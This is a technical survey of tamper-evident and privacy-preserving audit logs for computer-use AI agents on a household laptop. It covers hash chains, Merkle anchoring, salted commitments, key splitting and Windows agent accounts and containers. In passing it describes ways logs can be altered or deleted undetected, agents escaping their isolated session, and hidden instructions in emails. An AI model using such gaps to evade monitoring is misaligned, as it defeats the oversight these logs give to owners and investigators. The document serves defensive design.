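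An operating-system log is also the most intrusive of the three on a shared laptop, since it can cover the son's own work as well as the agent's. The log can be large too. In their main network test, Paccagnella and colleagues used 11.8 KB of log data per second, which they considered a realistic rate for a server. At that rate, a machine would produce about a gigabyte of log data a day, even without screenshots.

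Zhang's PunkGo is one of the few designs intended for personal computers. It is a separate program that checks whether an agent may take an action and adds the action to a Merkle tree, but does not carry out the action. For commands, the agent runs the command and then submits the result. PunkGo checks the result's format but not whether it is true.

PunkGo also does not log actions it rejects. In a test of 20 actions, it recorded the 15 permitted ones and none of the five that exceeded the agent's permissions. Zhang presents this as a deliberate trade-off and says an optional setting could record rejections. The omission is serious for an investigator, because failed attempts were among the best clues in the Medicare case.

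Comparing logs from two recorders in different places could reveal missing entries in either one. If the operating system logs a deletion that the agent's log lacks, the agent's log is incomplete. Zhang proposes such comparisons as future work, but they first require a reliable way to match low-level file operations to the agent's actions.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine several of these methods in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and records eight things about each action:

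- the action the model proposed
- the rules that software applied to it
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed
- the information the agent had used
- the version of its code
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this text varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be off limits under a provider's contract. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, recommends logging this text.

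Each event goes into a hash chain. Every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree, combines its top hash with the result of the previous batch and sends the new 32-byte value to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. If M(t) is the top hash of batch t, the anchored value is

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)).

Deleting a whole batch breaks the link to the next one. The recorder must write identical events the same way, because "84.0" and "84.00" have different hashes. It therefore uses a strict binary format instead of JSON, a text format that allows several ways of writing the same data.

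The threat model assumes an adversary who takes over the computer and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. At least one safeguard has to survive the attack, such as the anchored values or a copy of the log on another machine. As in the older designs, nothing guarantees that entries written after the takeover are true.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed only those at the last entry, because there was no later entry to expose the change. Adding Merkle trees allowed these to be detected too. Only anchoring revealed a second history, in all ten cases, and there were no false alarms. The test conditions somewhat favoured detection at the last entry, since 10,000 divides evenly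 into batches of 100 and the recorder had already sealed the final batch. An intruder who acted midway through a batch could remove its latest events undetected unless another machine had a copy.

The full system added little time or storage per event. It took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. Sealing a batch and signing the blockchain transaction took longer, so the slowest 1% of events needed about 30 milliseconds or more. A check on 38 events from real coding sessions showed a similar pattern. These figures do not include the time and storage needed for a screenshot at every step.

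Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost a projected $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, batches of that size leave up to 100 seconds of activity unanchored. A household session of forty actions would not fill a batch, so a home version should anchor at the end of each session, which would cost less than a quarter of a cent on the cheaper network.

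A blockchain is not always worthwhile, however. Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for an organisation's internal checks, and that parties who can agree on a witness in advance may do better with a timestamping service. They did not test these alternatives against their own system. The blockchain also publishes the time of each anchor and the address that sent it, so anyone who linked the address to the household could see when the household's agent had been active.

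The log's structure made a larger difference in a simulated investigation. When the researchers searched a plain log for checks by a safety rule, they got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. Using the recorder's separate fields, they found only the relevant one. They had written the queries and planted the failures themselves, so the test is better evidence that labelled fields are useful than of how well they would work in a real case.

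Completeness was explicitly not a goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log will omit it and still match the anchored value. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had altered the gateway, but actions might still bypass it.

### Computers that audit one another

Paccagnella and colleagues designed CUSTOS for organisations with many networked machines, where an intruder may gain full control of one and erase its logs. It relies on an enclave, an isolated area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. The enclave keeps a running hash of the operating system's log and holds the key used to sign it.

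To save time, the enclave signs only when another machine challenges it. Every few seconds, each machine picks several others at random and requests their latest entries. It checks the signatures and stores a copy, so the entries survive if the original machine loses them. Adding an event to the running hash takes 0.92 microseconds, which would allow more than a million events per second. In tests on ordinary server and scientific programs, the system increased running time by 1.3% to 6.4%.

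On a network of 100 virtual machines in the cloud, each machine challenged four others every ten seconds. In 98.4% of cases, a machine received its next challenge within ten seconds, and the longest wait was just under 28. The researchers then replayed an attack in which an intruder entered through the Firefox browser, took full control of a machine and immediately erased its logs. Other machines already had copies of everything except the last two seconds before the erasure, and the next challenge exposed the erasure three seconds after it happened. The missing two seconds included the step that gave the intruder full control. The machines only simulated the enclaves, so this part of the study tested the auditing procedure more than the hardware's resistance to attack.

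An intruder might kill the logging program before it can sign the latest entries. CUSTOS detects this because a hardware counter no longer matches the last saved state, and the logging program then fails to restart normally. But a power cut has the same effect, so an administrator has to investigate the cause.

### Lost entries and slow searches

A recorder in the right place can still lose entries when several programs write to it at once. Jing (2026) measured this in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* on a Windows 11 computer whose agent log was a simple text file. The log lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing at once, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also left incomplete.

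Jing fixed the problem by making each program lock the file, write the record in one operation and wait until it had reached the disk. No records disappeared in five tests at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Programs that share a hash chain must also take turns writing, because if two of them read the same latest fingerprint and both add an entry, the chain splits. PunkGo and the Agent Flight Recorder avoid this by letting only one process write.

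The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, which made losses harder to notice. Jing recommends a dedicated check that counts these lines. Otherwise an owner could mistake an accidentally damaged log for a complete one.

Search time also grew with the log. At 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading backwards from the end reduced these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. If each action adds one line, a household with one forty-action session a day would take more than three years to reach 50,000 lines, so speed is unlikely to be its main problem.

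### What a home computer lacks

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the deployer of an agent responsible for tamper evidence and log protection. In a company, the deployer can be a security department with its own server. At home, it is usually the person who installed the agent, who may later be a party to a dispute.

That person often has administrator rights as well. PunkGo defends its log against the agent, but Zhang explicitly says it does not defend against an adversary with full control of the operating system. Such an adversary could stop the program, alter the stored records and rebuild the tree. If the mother is the administrator, she can do all of this, and so can the son if he knows her password. Running the agent under a separate account without administrator rights would keep it away from the log but would not restrict the mother or the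 son.

A home laptop also spends much of its time asleep or offline. Under CUSTOS, a machine that does not answer a challenge in time triggers an alert, so closing the lid could look like an attack. Hibernation creates a problem for forward integrity too, because it writes memory to disk, where a copy of an old key might survive after the recorder has erased the original.

A household has too few computers to protect a log well by storing copies on other machines. In the CUSTOS calculation, if an intruder controls about half of 100 machines and the system makes four copies of each part of the log, the chance that all four go to compromised machines is below 6%. For a household with three computers, two of them compromised, the same formula gives a 50% chance that a single copy goes to a compromised machine. A household also has no administrator on duty to find out whether an alert was caused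 by an intruder or a flat battery.

A simple witness is easier to arrange. Schneier and Kelsey describe computers that record each other's latest fingerprints, and a relative's laptop could record the log's fingerprint at the end of each session. They also describe starting a log over the telephone by reading out about 22 digits. The mother could text the latest fingerprint to her sister, although a bank might prefer a witness outside the family.

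How much of this the mother needs depends on whom she has to convince. If she only wants to know what the agent did, a log the agent cannot change may be enough. To persuade the bank or the developer, she needs a fingerprint of the log sent off the laptop before the dispute began, because one she hands over afterwards proves only that the log has not changed since she handed it over.

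## Proving what happened without handing over the whole log

A witness who holds the latest fingerprint of the mother's log can help her prove that nobody has changed it. But the bank needs every entry to check a hash chain from the start, and one of those entries is the screenshot with her sister's email. She needs a way to prove that a few entries are genuine without revealing the rest.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

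*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that keeps private content out of the log altogether. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The format is not a standard. The IETF's page lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream, so no IETF group has adopted it. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and until then the IETF allows it to be cited only as "work in progress".

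In AGTP-LOG, a competing proposal submitted to the IETF in May (IETF, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own record. Another competing IETF draft proposes an architecture that links intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across the records of several systems.

Each entry in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. For the click on Pay, they would hold roughly this:

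| Fields | Content for the payment |
|---|---|
| Entry ID, previous entry's ID, session ID | Random identifiers that fix the entry's place |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:14:09.120 |
| Agent, version | The name and version of the agent's software |
| Action type, details | A tool call, the tool's name and a hash of the parameters |
| Outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| Trust level | How well the agent can prove its identity, from L0 to L4 |
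| Phase | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| Previous hash | The link in the hash chain |

Sharif added the phase field after programmers who had used the first version pointed out that an entry written after the event cannot prove that a rule stopped anything. The recorder must now log a refusal before the action would have run.

The format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores their SHA-256 hashes instead. Private details can still get in through error entries, which need a readable message, and through the free-text reason a person can give for overriding the agent. In Sharif's example of a £500 transfer, the amount also appears unhashed as a "cost estimate".

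When a person has a right to have an entry deleted, the recorder replaces it with a tombstone, which keeps the entry's ID, time, place in the chain and type of action, adds the date and reason for the deletion, and omits the rest of the content. But the next entry contains a hash of the old content, which the tombstone no longer matches. Sharif therefore stores the original entry's hash in the tombstone, so that checking software can accept the break.

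This makes a lawful deletion hard to tell apart from the destruction of evidence. If the son can write to the log file, he can replace the payment entry with a tombstone that cites data-protection law and copy in the old hash. The signature on the original entry can't be used to expose him because the content it covers no longer exists, so catching him would require a separate record of deletion requests.

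Sharif also recommends that the tombstone keep a hash of the deleted content as proof that it existed, and writes that nobody can recover the original from the hash. That is true in practice for a long email, but not for something short and predictable.

### Guessing what a hash hides

Nobody can reverse a hash function, but someone can still discover a short input by hashing guesses until one matches. Suppose the bank texts a four-digit code to confirm the payment, and the agent types it in. Someone with the log can hash all 10,000 possible codes and compare each result with the hash in the log. At Sharif's estimate of about 0.01 milliseconds per hash, this takes about a tenth of a second.

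Hashing several details together slows the search, but often not by enough. A list of 1,000 likely payees and every amount up to €1,000, to the cent, gives 100 million combinations, which would take about 17 minutes to try at the same speed. For a single detail, the OpenWallet Foundation's *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 guesses.

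Some of the sample hashes in Sharif's draft are easy to identify. As far as the draft prints them, the hash of a sanctions check's input matches that of the word "test", and the hash of the payment's parameters matches that of the digit 2. These are evidently placeholders, but they show how little a hash conceals when the content is a common word or a single digit.

If the log stores only a hash of the aunt's email, nobody can recover the text by guessing, because there are too many possible emails to try. But anyone who already has a copy can hash it and confirm that the agent saw it. Anyone reading the log can also see when the same content appears more than once, because identical content always produces the same hash.

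*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system for company agents in which the customer keeps the raw details of an action, and the permanent ledger holds a plain hash of them and their size in bytes. The system is designed to let an auditor who later receives the details check them against the hash. An outsider with access to the ledger could test guesses the same way, and the size would help narrow them down.

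### Adding a random secret

To prevent guessing, the recorder can hash the content together with a long random number, known as a salt. The result is a commitment:

C = H(r, m),

where m is the content, r is the salt and H is the hash function. RFC 9901, an IETF specification from November 2025 for digital credentials, recommends at least 128 random bits and requires a fresh salt for every item. For the four-digit code, someone who doesn't know the salt would have to search 10,000 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10⁴², instead of 10,000.

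To reveal the code later, the mother hands over m and r, and the investigator recomputes C. She cannot pretend that the agent typed a different code, because she would need to find another code and salt with the same hash. The salt has to stay secret until then. If the recorder stores it unencrypted next to the commitment, anyone with the log can again find the code in at most 10,000 guesses.

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) suggest logging identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping the full text in an encrypted store. A keyed hash is computed with a secret key, which can be reused for many entries. Outsiders without the key cannot guess the identifiers, but they can see when one recurs, which helps to trace it through the log. But an investigator needs the key to check even one identifier, and could then use it to guess the others. A separate salt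 for each entry is better if the owner wants to disclose entries one at a time.

### Building the log step by step

A private log for the household's laptop could combine salted commitments, encryption and a Merkle tree, which joins hashes in pairs until a single top hash remains.

1. The recorder divides each entry into an open part and a private part. The open part holds the entry's number and the kind of action. The private part, m, holds the exact time, the typed text and any screenshot.
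2. The recorder draws a random salt r and a random key k, computes C = H(r, m), and uses k to encrypt r and m together. The encrypted file stays on the laptop.
3. The recorder adds the open part and C to the Merkle tree.
4. At the end of each session, it sends the 32-byte top hash to a witness.
5. To disclose an entry, the owner decrypts it and gives the investigator the open part, r, m and the hashes on the path to the top. The investigator recomputes C and then the top hash, and compares the result with the witness's copy.
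6. To delete an entry, the owner destroys k. Nobody can then read the encrypted file. Nobody can guess the content from C either, because the only copy of the salt was in that file.

After a deletion, the open part and the hash C remain in the tree, so the log verifies as before. With a tombstone, the software would have to make an exception for a break in the log. The recorder can log the deletion as a new entry with its date and reason, so an investigator who asks for a missing entry can see whether anyone accounted for it at the time. Whether the remaining hash counts as personal data is a separate legal question.

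Destroying a 32-byte key is easier than finding every copy of a screenshot, especially if some are in backups. But the keys have to stay out of those backups, since an old copy of a key would make its entry readable again.

The keys also have to be independent of one another, so that a destroyed key can't be generated again. In the Agent Flight Recorder, by contrast, a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates a key for each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed this so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys without being able to work out the rest. But destroying one event's key doesn't delete the event, because the recorder can generate the key again. Deletion requires destroying or replacing the batch key. Anyone who obtains the batch key, through a subpoena for instance, can read the entire batch.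 Bindschaedler and colleagues also don't mention salting the hash that the log stores for each event, so someone might be able to identify a predictable event by guessing its contents and checking the guess against the hash.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses a simpler method. The program runs on a separate computer from the agent, approves or refuses the agent's tool calls, and stores their contents in encrypted form. To delete an entry, it clears the encrypted text but leaves the row in the log, so the hash chain remains intact. The program holds one master key for all the contents, so whoever runs it can read everything it has not deleted, and a backup of a deleted entry would stay readable.

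### Disclosing 12 entries out of 10,000

At forty actions a day, the household's log would reach 10,000 entries in 250 days. Suppose the mother then finds that the electricity company has received €840 instead of €84. The bank's investigator asks her for 12 entries. One is the son's request, ten are consecutive entries around the payment, and one is from three months earlier, when the agent saved the company's account details in its memory.

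For a log of this length, Zhang measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, per proof. Twelve proofs take at most 5,376 bytes, and twelve 16-byte salts add 192, for a total of at most 5,568 bytes on top of the entries. The actual total is lower because the ten neighbouring entries share most of their path to the top.

The investigator learns what the son asked for, what the agent typed, what was on the screen and whether anybody approved the payment. The witness's copy of the top hash shows that all 12 entries were in the log before the dispute. The contents of the other 9,988 entries remain hidden, and nobody can guess them from the hashes in the proofs.

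Ten of the entries are consecutive, so if the mother left out the one in which she approved €840, a gap in the numbering would reveal it. If the household deleted entries after 60 days, the one from three months earlier would be gone, and the investigator could see the wrong account number but not where the agent had found it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any part of a session that feeds the agent's memory for as long as the memory lasts.

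Disclosing a whole entry still reveals too much when it includes a screenshot, because the picture of the payment page also shows the aunt's email. The recorder could cut each screenshot into 16 tiles and commit to each tile with its own salted hash, which would add 512 bytes per screenshot. The mother could then reveal the payment form and withhold the webmail. RFC 9901 uses the same method for the fields of a credential, so a person can prove their country of residence without showing their street. If the investigator suspected that an email had contained hidden instructions, the mother would have to reveal those tiles too.

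Proof of authenticity also makes a leak more harmful. RFC 9901 warns of this for signed personal data, and the warning applies equally to a log. If the bank leaks the file, the aunt cannot plausibly claim that the email about her diagnosis is fake.

### What times and counts still reveal

The witness learns when each session ended. The investigator can estimate the number of entries from the length of a proof. For example, a proof with 14 hashes means there are between 8,193 and 16,384 entries.

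A full index, with the exact time and type of all 10,000 actions, would reveal much more. The investigator could see when the family was away, and perhaps a run of sessions at three in the morning while the mother was in hospital. The design therefore keeps exact times in the private part. An entry's number shows its place in the order, and its time is visible only when the owner opens the entry.

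RFC 9901 describes two further precautions for credentials. Decoy hashes, which have no content behind them, hide how many real items there are, and rounding times to the day makes records harder to link. Decoys make the log larger, though, and an investigator cannot match a rounded time to a bank statement until the owner discloses the exact time.

The open part can reveal too much. Oswal sorted 19 fields from five types of company action by how much of each a rule-checking program needs to see. The program receives eleven unchanged and six in reduced form, such as the domain of an email address or the folder that contains a file. It never receives the other two, an email's subject and a payment's memo. Even a reduced field can be revealing, since the name of a specialist medical service suggests what an agent contacted it about. Oswal knows of no remedy for that.

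An early version of the rule for file paths, meant to remove identifying numbers, also failed. It let "patient-record-778812" through because the number was part of a longer name. Oswal then dropped the last part of every path instead of trying to clean it. The household would need the same rule, since a file might be called "biopsy-letter".

### Who holds the key

Each log entry needs its own key, so in practice one access key would encrypt the whole list of keys. The owner can keep that access key, give it to an outside party such as a log service, or split it between two parties who must both agree before anyone can read an entry.

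To split the key 739 into two shares, the recorder picks a random first share, say 285. The second share is then 554, because adding the two digit by digit and ignoring any carried tens gives 739. Someone who has only 285 learns nothing about the key, since every key from 000 to 999 is still possible. A real key is longer, but the principle is the same.

| Situation | Owner alone | Outside key holder | Two parties who must agree |
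|---|---|---|---|
| Owner destroys evidence | The content is gone, but the witness's hash shows that the log existed | The owner can still delete the encrypted files | The owner can delete the files or destroy one share |
| Someone coerces the owner | They can read everything | They have to make the owner request access | The second party can refuse |
| Laptop is lost | The content is gone without a backup of files and key | The key survives, but not the files without a backup | As with the outside holder, if a spare of the owner's share exists |
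| Legal demand | It goes to the owner | It can go to the holder without the owner knowing | It has to reach both parties |

None of the three rules stops an owner from deleting files on their own laptop. If the evidence has to survive deletion, someone else needs a copy of the encrypted files, which breaks the rule that content stays on the machine. If the outside key holder also has that copy, it can read the household's entire log. If the key is divided, a storage company can keep the copy without being able to read it, as long as the company holds no more than one share.

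A second party protects a coerced owner only if it checks each request before releasing its share. If it releases the share whenever a request comes from the mother's account, a partner who is coercing her has as much access as she does. A waiting period and a phone call would help, but they would also delay an urgent investigation.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes China's national identity system for agents, which divides knowledge between two agencies, though it protects people's identities rather than logs. One public agency knows who people are but not which agents they own, while the second holds the links to agents but no identities. To identify an owner, an authority must legally compel both agencies separately, which leaves two paper trails. Each agent still has a permanent public identifier, so observers can connect its activities without knowing who owns it.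 Dividing the access key to the household's log would also require an authority to compel two parties, but if it succeeded against both, it could still open all 10,000 entries.

An outside holder could also use the key without telling the owner. CORDE, the system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), addresses a similar problem in AI services that run on protected hardware. Before the service releases any of a user's data, it must record what it will release and to whom in a ledger that the user can read. A key holder bound by the same rule could not open the mother's log without leaving a record for her.

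Who holds the second share matters as much as the rule. If the son holds it, his mother cannot read his conversations with the agent without his consent, but he can also block an inquiry into his own payment. Another relative or a company would have less reason to block one. With three shares, any two of which open the log, a lost laptop would not lock it permanently, but the other two holders could open it without the mother. The aunt has no say in any of these arrangements unless somebody gives her a share.

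### What researchers have built and tested

Several systems contain parts of this design, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on a computer-use agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed five configurations, none of which included encryption. Kodathala tested whether aiAuthZ could stop attacks that work through tool calls. Oswal's system runs in a few private pilots with companies.

*Mandato* (2026) is a system that enforces signed permissions on agents' actions. It logs commitments to the sensitive details of a call, so the operator can disclose those details later without keeping personal data in bulk. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends hashes and external encrypted storage for shared records of work by people and agents, but acknowledges that the protocol does not fully solve the problem of keeping the records' contents confidential.

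*PerceptFence* (2026) filters what an AI assistant receives when a user shares their screen, and is the system closest to home use. Its log records the filter's decisions but not the text on the screen. It was tested only on synthetic examples. A hash chain links the log's entries, but checking the chain does not show whether someone has deleted entries from the end.

Shah and Kathrotia provide the best evidence that an investigator can learn a lot without reading everything. Their records average 524 bytes and consist mostly of identifiers, hashes and labels that show where content came from. In 120 runs with planted faults, these records led to the exact step that caused the fault 98.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Without the links between pieces of content, the figure fell to 48.3%. The 98.3% figure relied partly on checks in which a model reads some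 of the text, but the automatic checks alone reached 91.7%. Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults themselves and say that desktop agents still need thorough testing.

Screenshots are the main obstacle. A hash can confirm that a screenshot is genuine, but somebody has to keep the screenshot itself, because the screen will have changed by the time an investigator asks to see it. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for the text records. At that rate, the household's 10,000 entries would take up a few gigabytes to tens of gigabytes, and any encrypted copy kept outside the home would be just as large.

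## Separate Windows accounts for agents

A log entry protected by encryption and hash chains can still name the wrong actor. This could easily happen on the household's laptop, because an agent, like any program, normally runs under the Windows account of the person who started it.

Suppose the son asks an agent to clear duplicates out of his Documents folder, and a scan of the home insurance policy disappears. Windows can record the deletion in its Security log if an administrator has switched on auditing for that folder. Depending on the agent's account, the entry would look roughly like this:

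| Field | Agent uses the son's account | Agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 10:31:07 | Tuesday, 10:31:07 |
| Account | Son | Agent |
| Program | File Explorer | File Explorer |
| Action | Delete | Delete |
| File | insurance-2026.pdf | insurance-2026.pdf |

If the agent deletes a file while using the son's account, the log entry is the same as if he had deleted it himself. The program name is also the same, because a computer-use agent clicks through File Explorer just as he does. If the agent has its own account, the account name in the entry shows that the agent deleted the file, without the need for a screenshot. An investigator would still need the transcript to find out who had asked the agent to tidy the folder and whether the request covered that file.

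### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft announced separate accounts for agents in October 2025. The first agent to use them was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps and files. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent does everything under a standard account, which has no administrator rights. It works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop. The user can watch, approve sensitive steps and take over at any time.

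If the son takes over the mouse halfway through a task, his clicks would presumably run under the agent's account, and the log would attribute them to the agent unless it also recorded the handover.

Windows treats the agent much like a second user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for preview testers, lists a known issue in which people who try to shut down the PC while Copilot Actions is active may see a warning that "someone else" is still using it.

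The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. This enables it for every user of the computer, so in the household the mother could enable it for her son without meaning to. In the first version, agents could get read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The only way to withdraw that access was to turn the feature off. Later preview versions ask for consent and let the user choose, for each agent, whether to allow access always, never or only after asking. According to the support page, the choice applies to all six folders together, so a user who lets an agent into Pictures to sort holiday photos also gives it access to Documents. Agents can also open any folder that every account on the computer can open.

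Consent is broader still for connectors, small programs that let an agent use an app or a Windows tool. Microsoft warns in its guidance on containing connectors that a user grants file access to the app they are working in, and that every connector the app uses can then reach the same files. An investigator could not tell from a record of the consent which connector had opened the insurance policy.

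### Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft extended the idea to agents from other developers. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that lets a developer list the files and network addresses an agent may use. Windows enforces the list while the agent runs, and the agent cannot change it.

MXC offers several kinds of container, and the choice affects attribution. Process isolation restricts a program but leaves it in the user's environment. It starts quickly, and GitHub's command-line coding agent uses it to limit what generated code can do. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session and account, cut off from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. Windows attributes everything that happens in the session to that account. The account can be local to the machine or come from Entra, Microsoft's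 identity service for organisations.

Tyler Holmwood read the source code two days after the announcement. His *MXC Internals* (2026) reports that session isolation creates a new agent account for each run. MXC then shares the permitted folders with that account, starts the session, runs the program, ends the session and removes the account. Because the agent is a different user, Windows by default denies it access to the person's profile, settings and stored secrets.

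Creating a new account for every run makes attribution more precise, because two runs on the same morning appear under different names. But by the time the son notices that the insurance policy is missing, the account used to delete it no longer exists, and its name is little help unless another record links it to a particular agent, request and person. The log's designer must ensure that this link is saved before Windows removes the account.

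Attribution also depends on the agent staying inside its own session. If it escaped into the son's account, any damage it did there would be attributed to him. In June, the MXC project warned against treating any of its containers as a security boundary yet, and session isolation was still experimental. Holmwood found a stopgap filter that silently dropped requests to share an entire drive or the Windows folder, because sharing a folder also shares everything inside it. The programmers' comments listed ways to get around the filter, such as links that point to a protected folder.

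The first release supported only non-interactive sessions, which suit background programs and commands better than computer-use agents, which have to see a screen and click on it. Microsoft left further capabilities to later releases.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that MXC was generally available. It also said that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, and that organisations would soon be able to monitor agents on their employees' PCs.

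### The tamper-evident log

The support page that describes the six folders also sets out the principle that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and that Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". An investigator could then compare the agent's log with the Windows log, as Zhang proposed for PunkGo.

Microsoft does not appear to have released such a log. The support page does not specify where the log would be stored, how long it would be kept or who could read it. In later announcements, Microsoft promises auditability but does not describe a hash chain or any other way to detect changes. Some press coverage made the system sound more finished than it was. VentureBeat's *Microsoft remakes Windows for an era of autonomous AI agents* reported that Windows "maintains detailed audit logs distinguishing agent actions from user actions",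 although the agent workspace was still available only as a private preview.

Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says administrators will be able to observe agent accounts with the account and event-log tools they already have. The Windows event log can record sign-ins, program starts and, with the right settings, access to files. Windows stores the log on the machine, where an administrator can read or clear it. Clearing it removes all earlier entries and leaves one recording that the log was cleared. The log does not record what was on the agent's screen or why the agent chose a file, so it could show that the agent deleted the insurance policy but not that the agent had mistaken it for a duplicate.

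| Element | Latest status Microsoft has given |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace | Preview, off by default |
| Execution Containers | Generally available since October 2026 |
| Entra identities that separate agents from people on a PC | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Agents' actions in the ordinary event log | Announced for administrators in November 2025 |
| Tamper-evident log that verifies agents' actions | A principle, with no release announced |

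A good audit log requires a separate identity for the agent, but Microsoft's announcements sometimes conflate the two. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced Agent ID, an identifier distinct from the user's, as a way to audit every action an agent takes. But an identifier can only label actions that are recorded. If nobody has turned on auditing for the Documents folder, the agent can delete a file there under its own identity without leaving a log entry.

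### Company computers and home computers

Microsoft sells several services that let an organisation's administrators control agents and read each laptop's log remotely. Intune, which manages devices, sends rules to the PC. A rule might allow a certain agent to run only inside a container with a fixed list of files. Entra supplies the agent's identity. Agent 365, launched in May 2026, gathers information about agents in one place.

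Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Many of these run on other companies' cloud platforms. On the platforms that support it, administrators can see what somebody asked an agent, what the agent did, which models and tools it used and whether it succeeded. The request is in the employee's own words, so an employer who uses the record to supervise the agent also learns something about the employee.

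Microsoft began by detecting the agents on employees' own PCs. Agent 365 could at first find only OpenClaw, but by November 2026 it recognised 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which drew on a report in Dark Reading. Administrators can restrict agents they haven't approved. Giving agents separate identities also helps employees, because a security team can cut off a suspicious agent without locking out its user.

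*Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) says that organisations will need new governance processes and stronger identity management to use these controls. A household has neither. Agent 365 and Intune are also services for organisations, so the mother cannot look up her son's agent in Agent 365 or use Intune to require that it run in a container.

The owner of an unmanaged home computer gets the parts that work locally. If she joins the preview, she can use agent accounts and set each agent's access to her folders. She benefits from Execution Containers when an app's developer has built them in. Microsoft's Defender antivirus also offers home users protection against prompt injection. To keep a record of deleted files, she would have to turn on auditing herself before the deletion, then find the right entry among thousands of others.

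The difference matters for evidence as well as convenience. Once a company's record has been copied off the laptop, someone who takes over the laptop cannot change that copy. The mother's event log is stored only on the computer whose history is in dispute, so it lacks that protection. But keeping the log there also means that no administrator elsewhere can read what her son asked an agent.

Microsoft also sells organisations a service, Windows 365 for Agents, that runs the agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres, instead of on the employee's machine. According to Microsoft's security overview, an agent with its own Entra account reserves a Cloud PC for one session, connects and does its work, possibly with a person watching. When the session ends, the system destroys the agent's credentials and resets the machine. Microsoft says security staff can trace the activity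 from the user's original request to the resulting actions.

A recording of the Cloud PC cannot show the employee's own desktop. But resetting the Cloud PC erases evidence an investigator might have found, such as a half-finished download or a changed setting. Investigators then can't examine the machine for actions the log missed, so a complete log matters more for a Cloud PC than for a laptop that someone can still examine.

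### Recording only the agent's desktop

The agent workspace could greatly improve privacy in the household. If the agent pays the electricity bill on its own desktop, the mother's webmail stays on hers. A recorder that captures only the agent's desktop then logs the amount, the payee and the Pay button, but not the email about the aunt's diagnosis.

The investigator also loses little when the email is left out, because an agent that cannot see the mother's desktop cannot have picked up hidden instructions from it. Everything that could have influenced the agent through the screen is on its own desktop, so a recording of that desktop can be both private and complete. Influences that arrive by another route, such as a shared file or the agent's memory, still need their own entries.

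The same separation can make an operating-system log less intrusive. Windows lets an administrator audit access to a folder by chosen accounts only. With a separate agent account, the log could list every file the agent opened without listing the files the son opened himself.

Some tasks bring private material onto the agent's desktop anyway. If the mother asks the agent to answer her sister's email, the agent has to open it. The electricity bill raises a smaller difficulty, because an agent with its own account can't use the passwords saved in the mother's account or the browser where she is already signed in to the electricity company. Somebody has to sign in for the agent or give it the password, and a recorder that stores keystrokes could then capture the password too.

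Microsoft promises only to limit the agent's view of the user's desktop, so the agent may still see some of it. Giving the agent its own desktop also does not guarantee that a recorder will capture only that desktop. A program that records every session on the computer would still capture the mother's webmail.

### Agents that stay in the user's session

People often want an agent to work with what they already have open. A programmer's coding agent, for example, edits the files on the screen and runs tests in the same window. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* uses this case to show how Windows handles an agent in the user's own session. Windows can tag the processes the agent starts, so anyone reading a log can tell them from the programmer's. Individual tools and generated code can still run inside containers.

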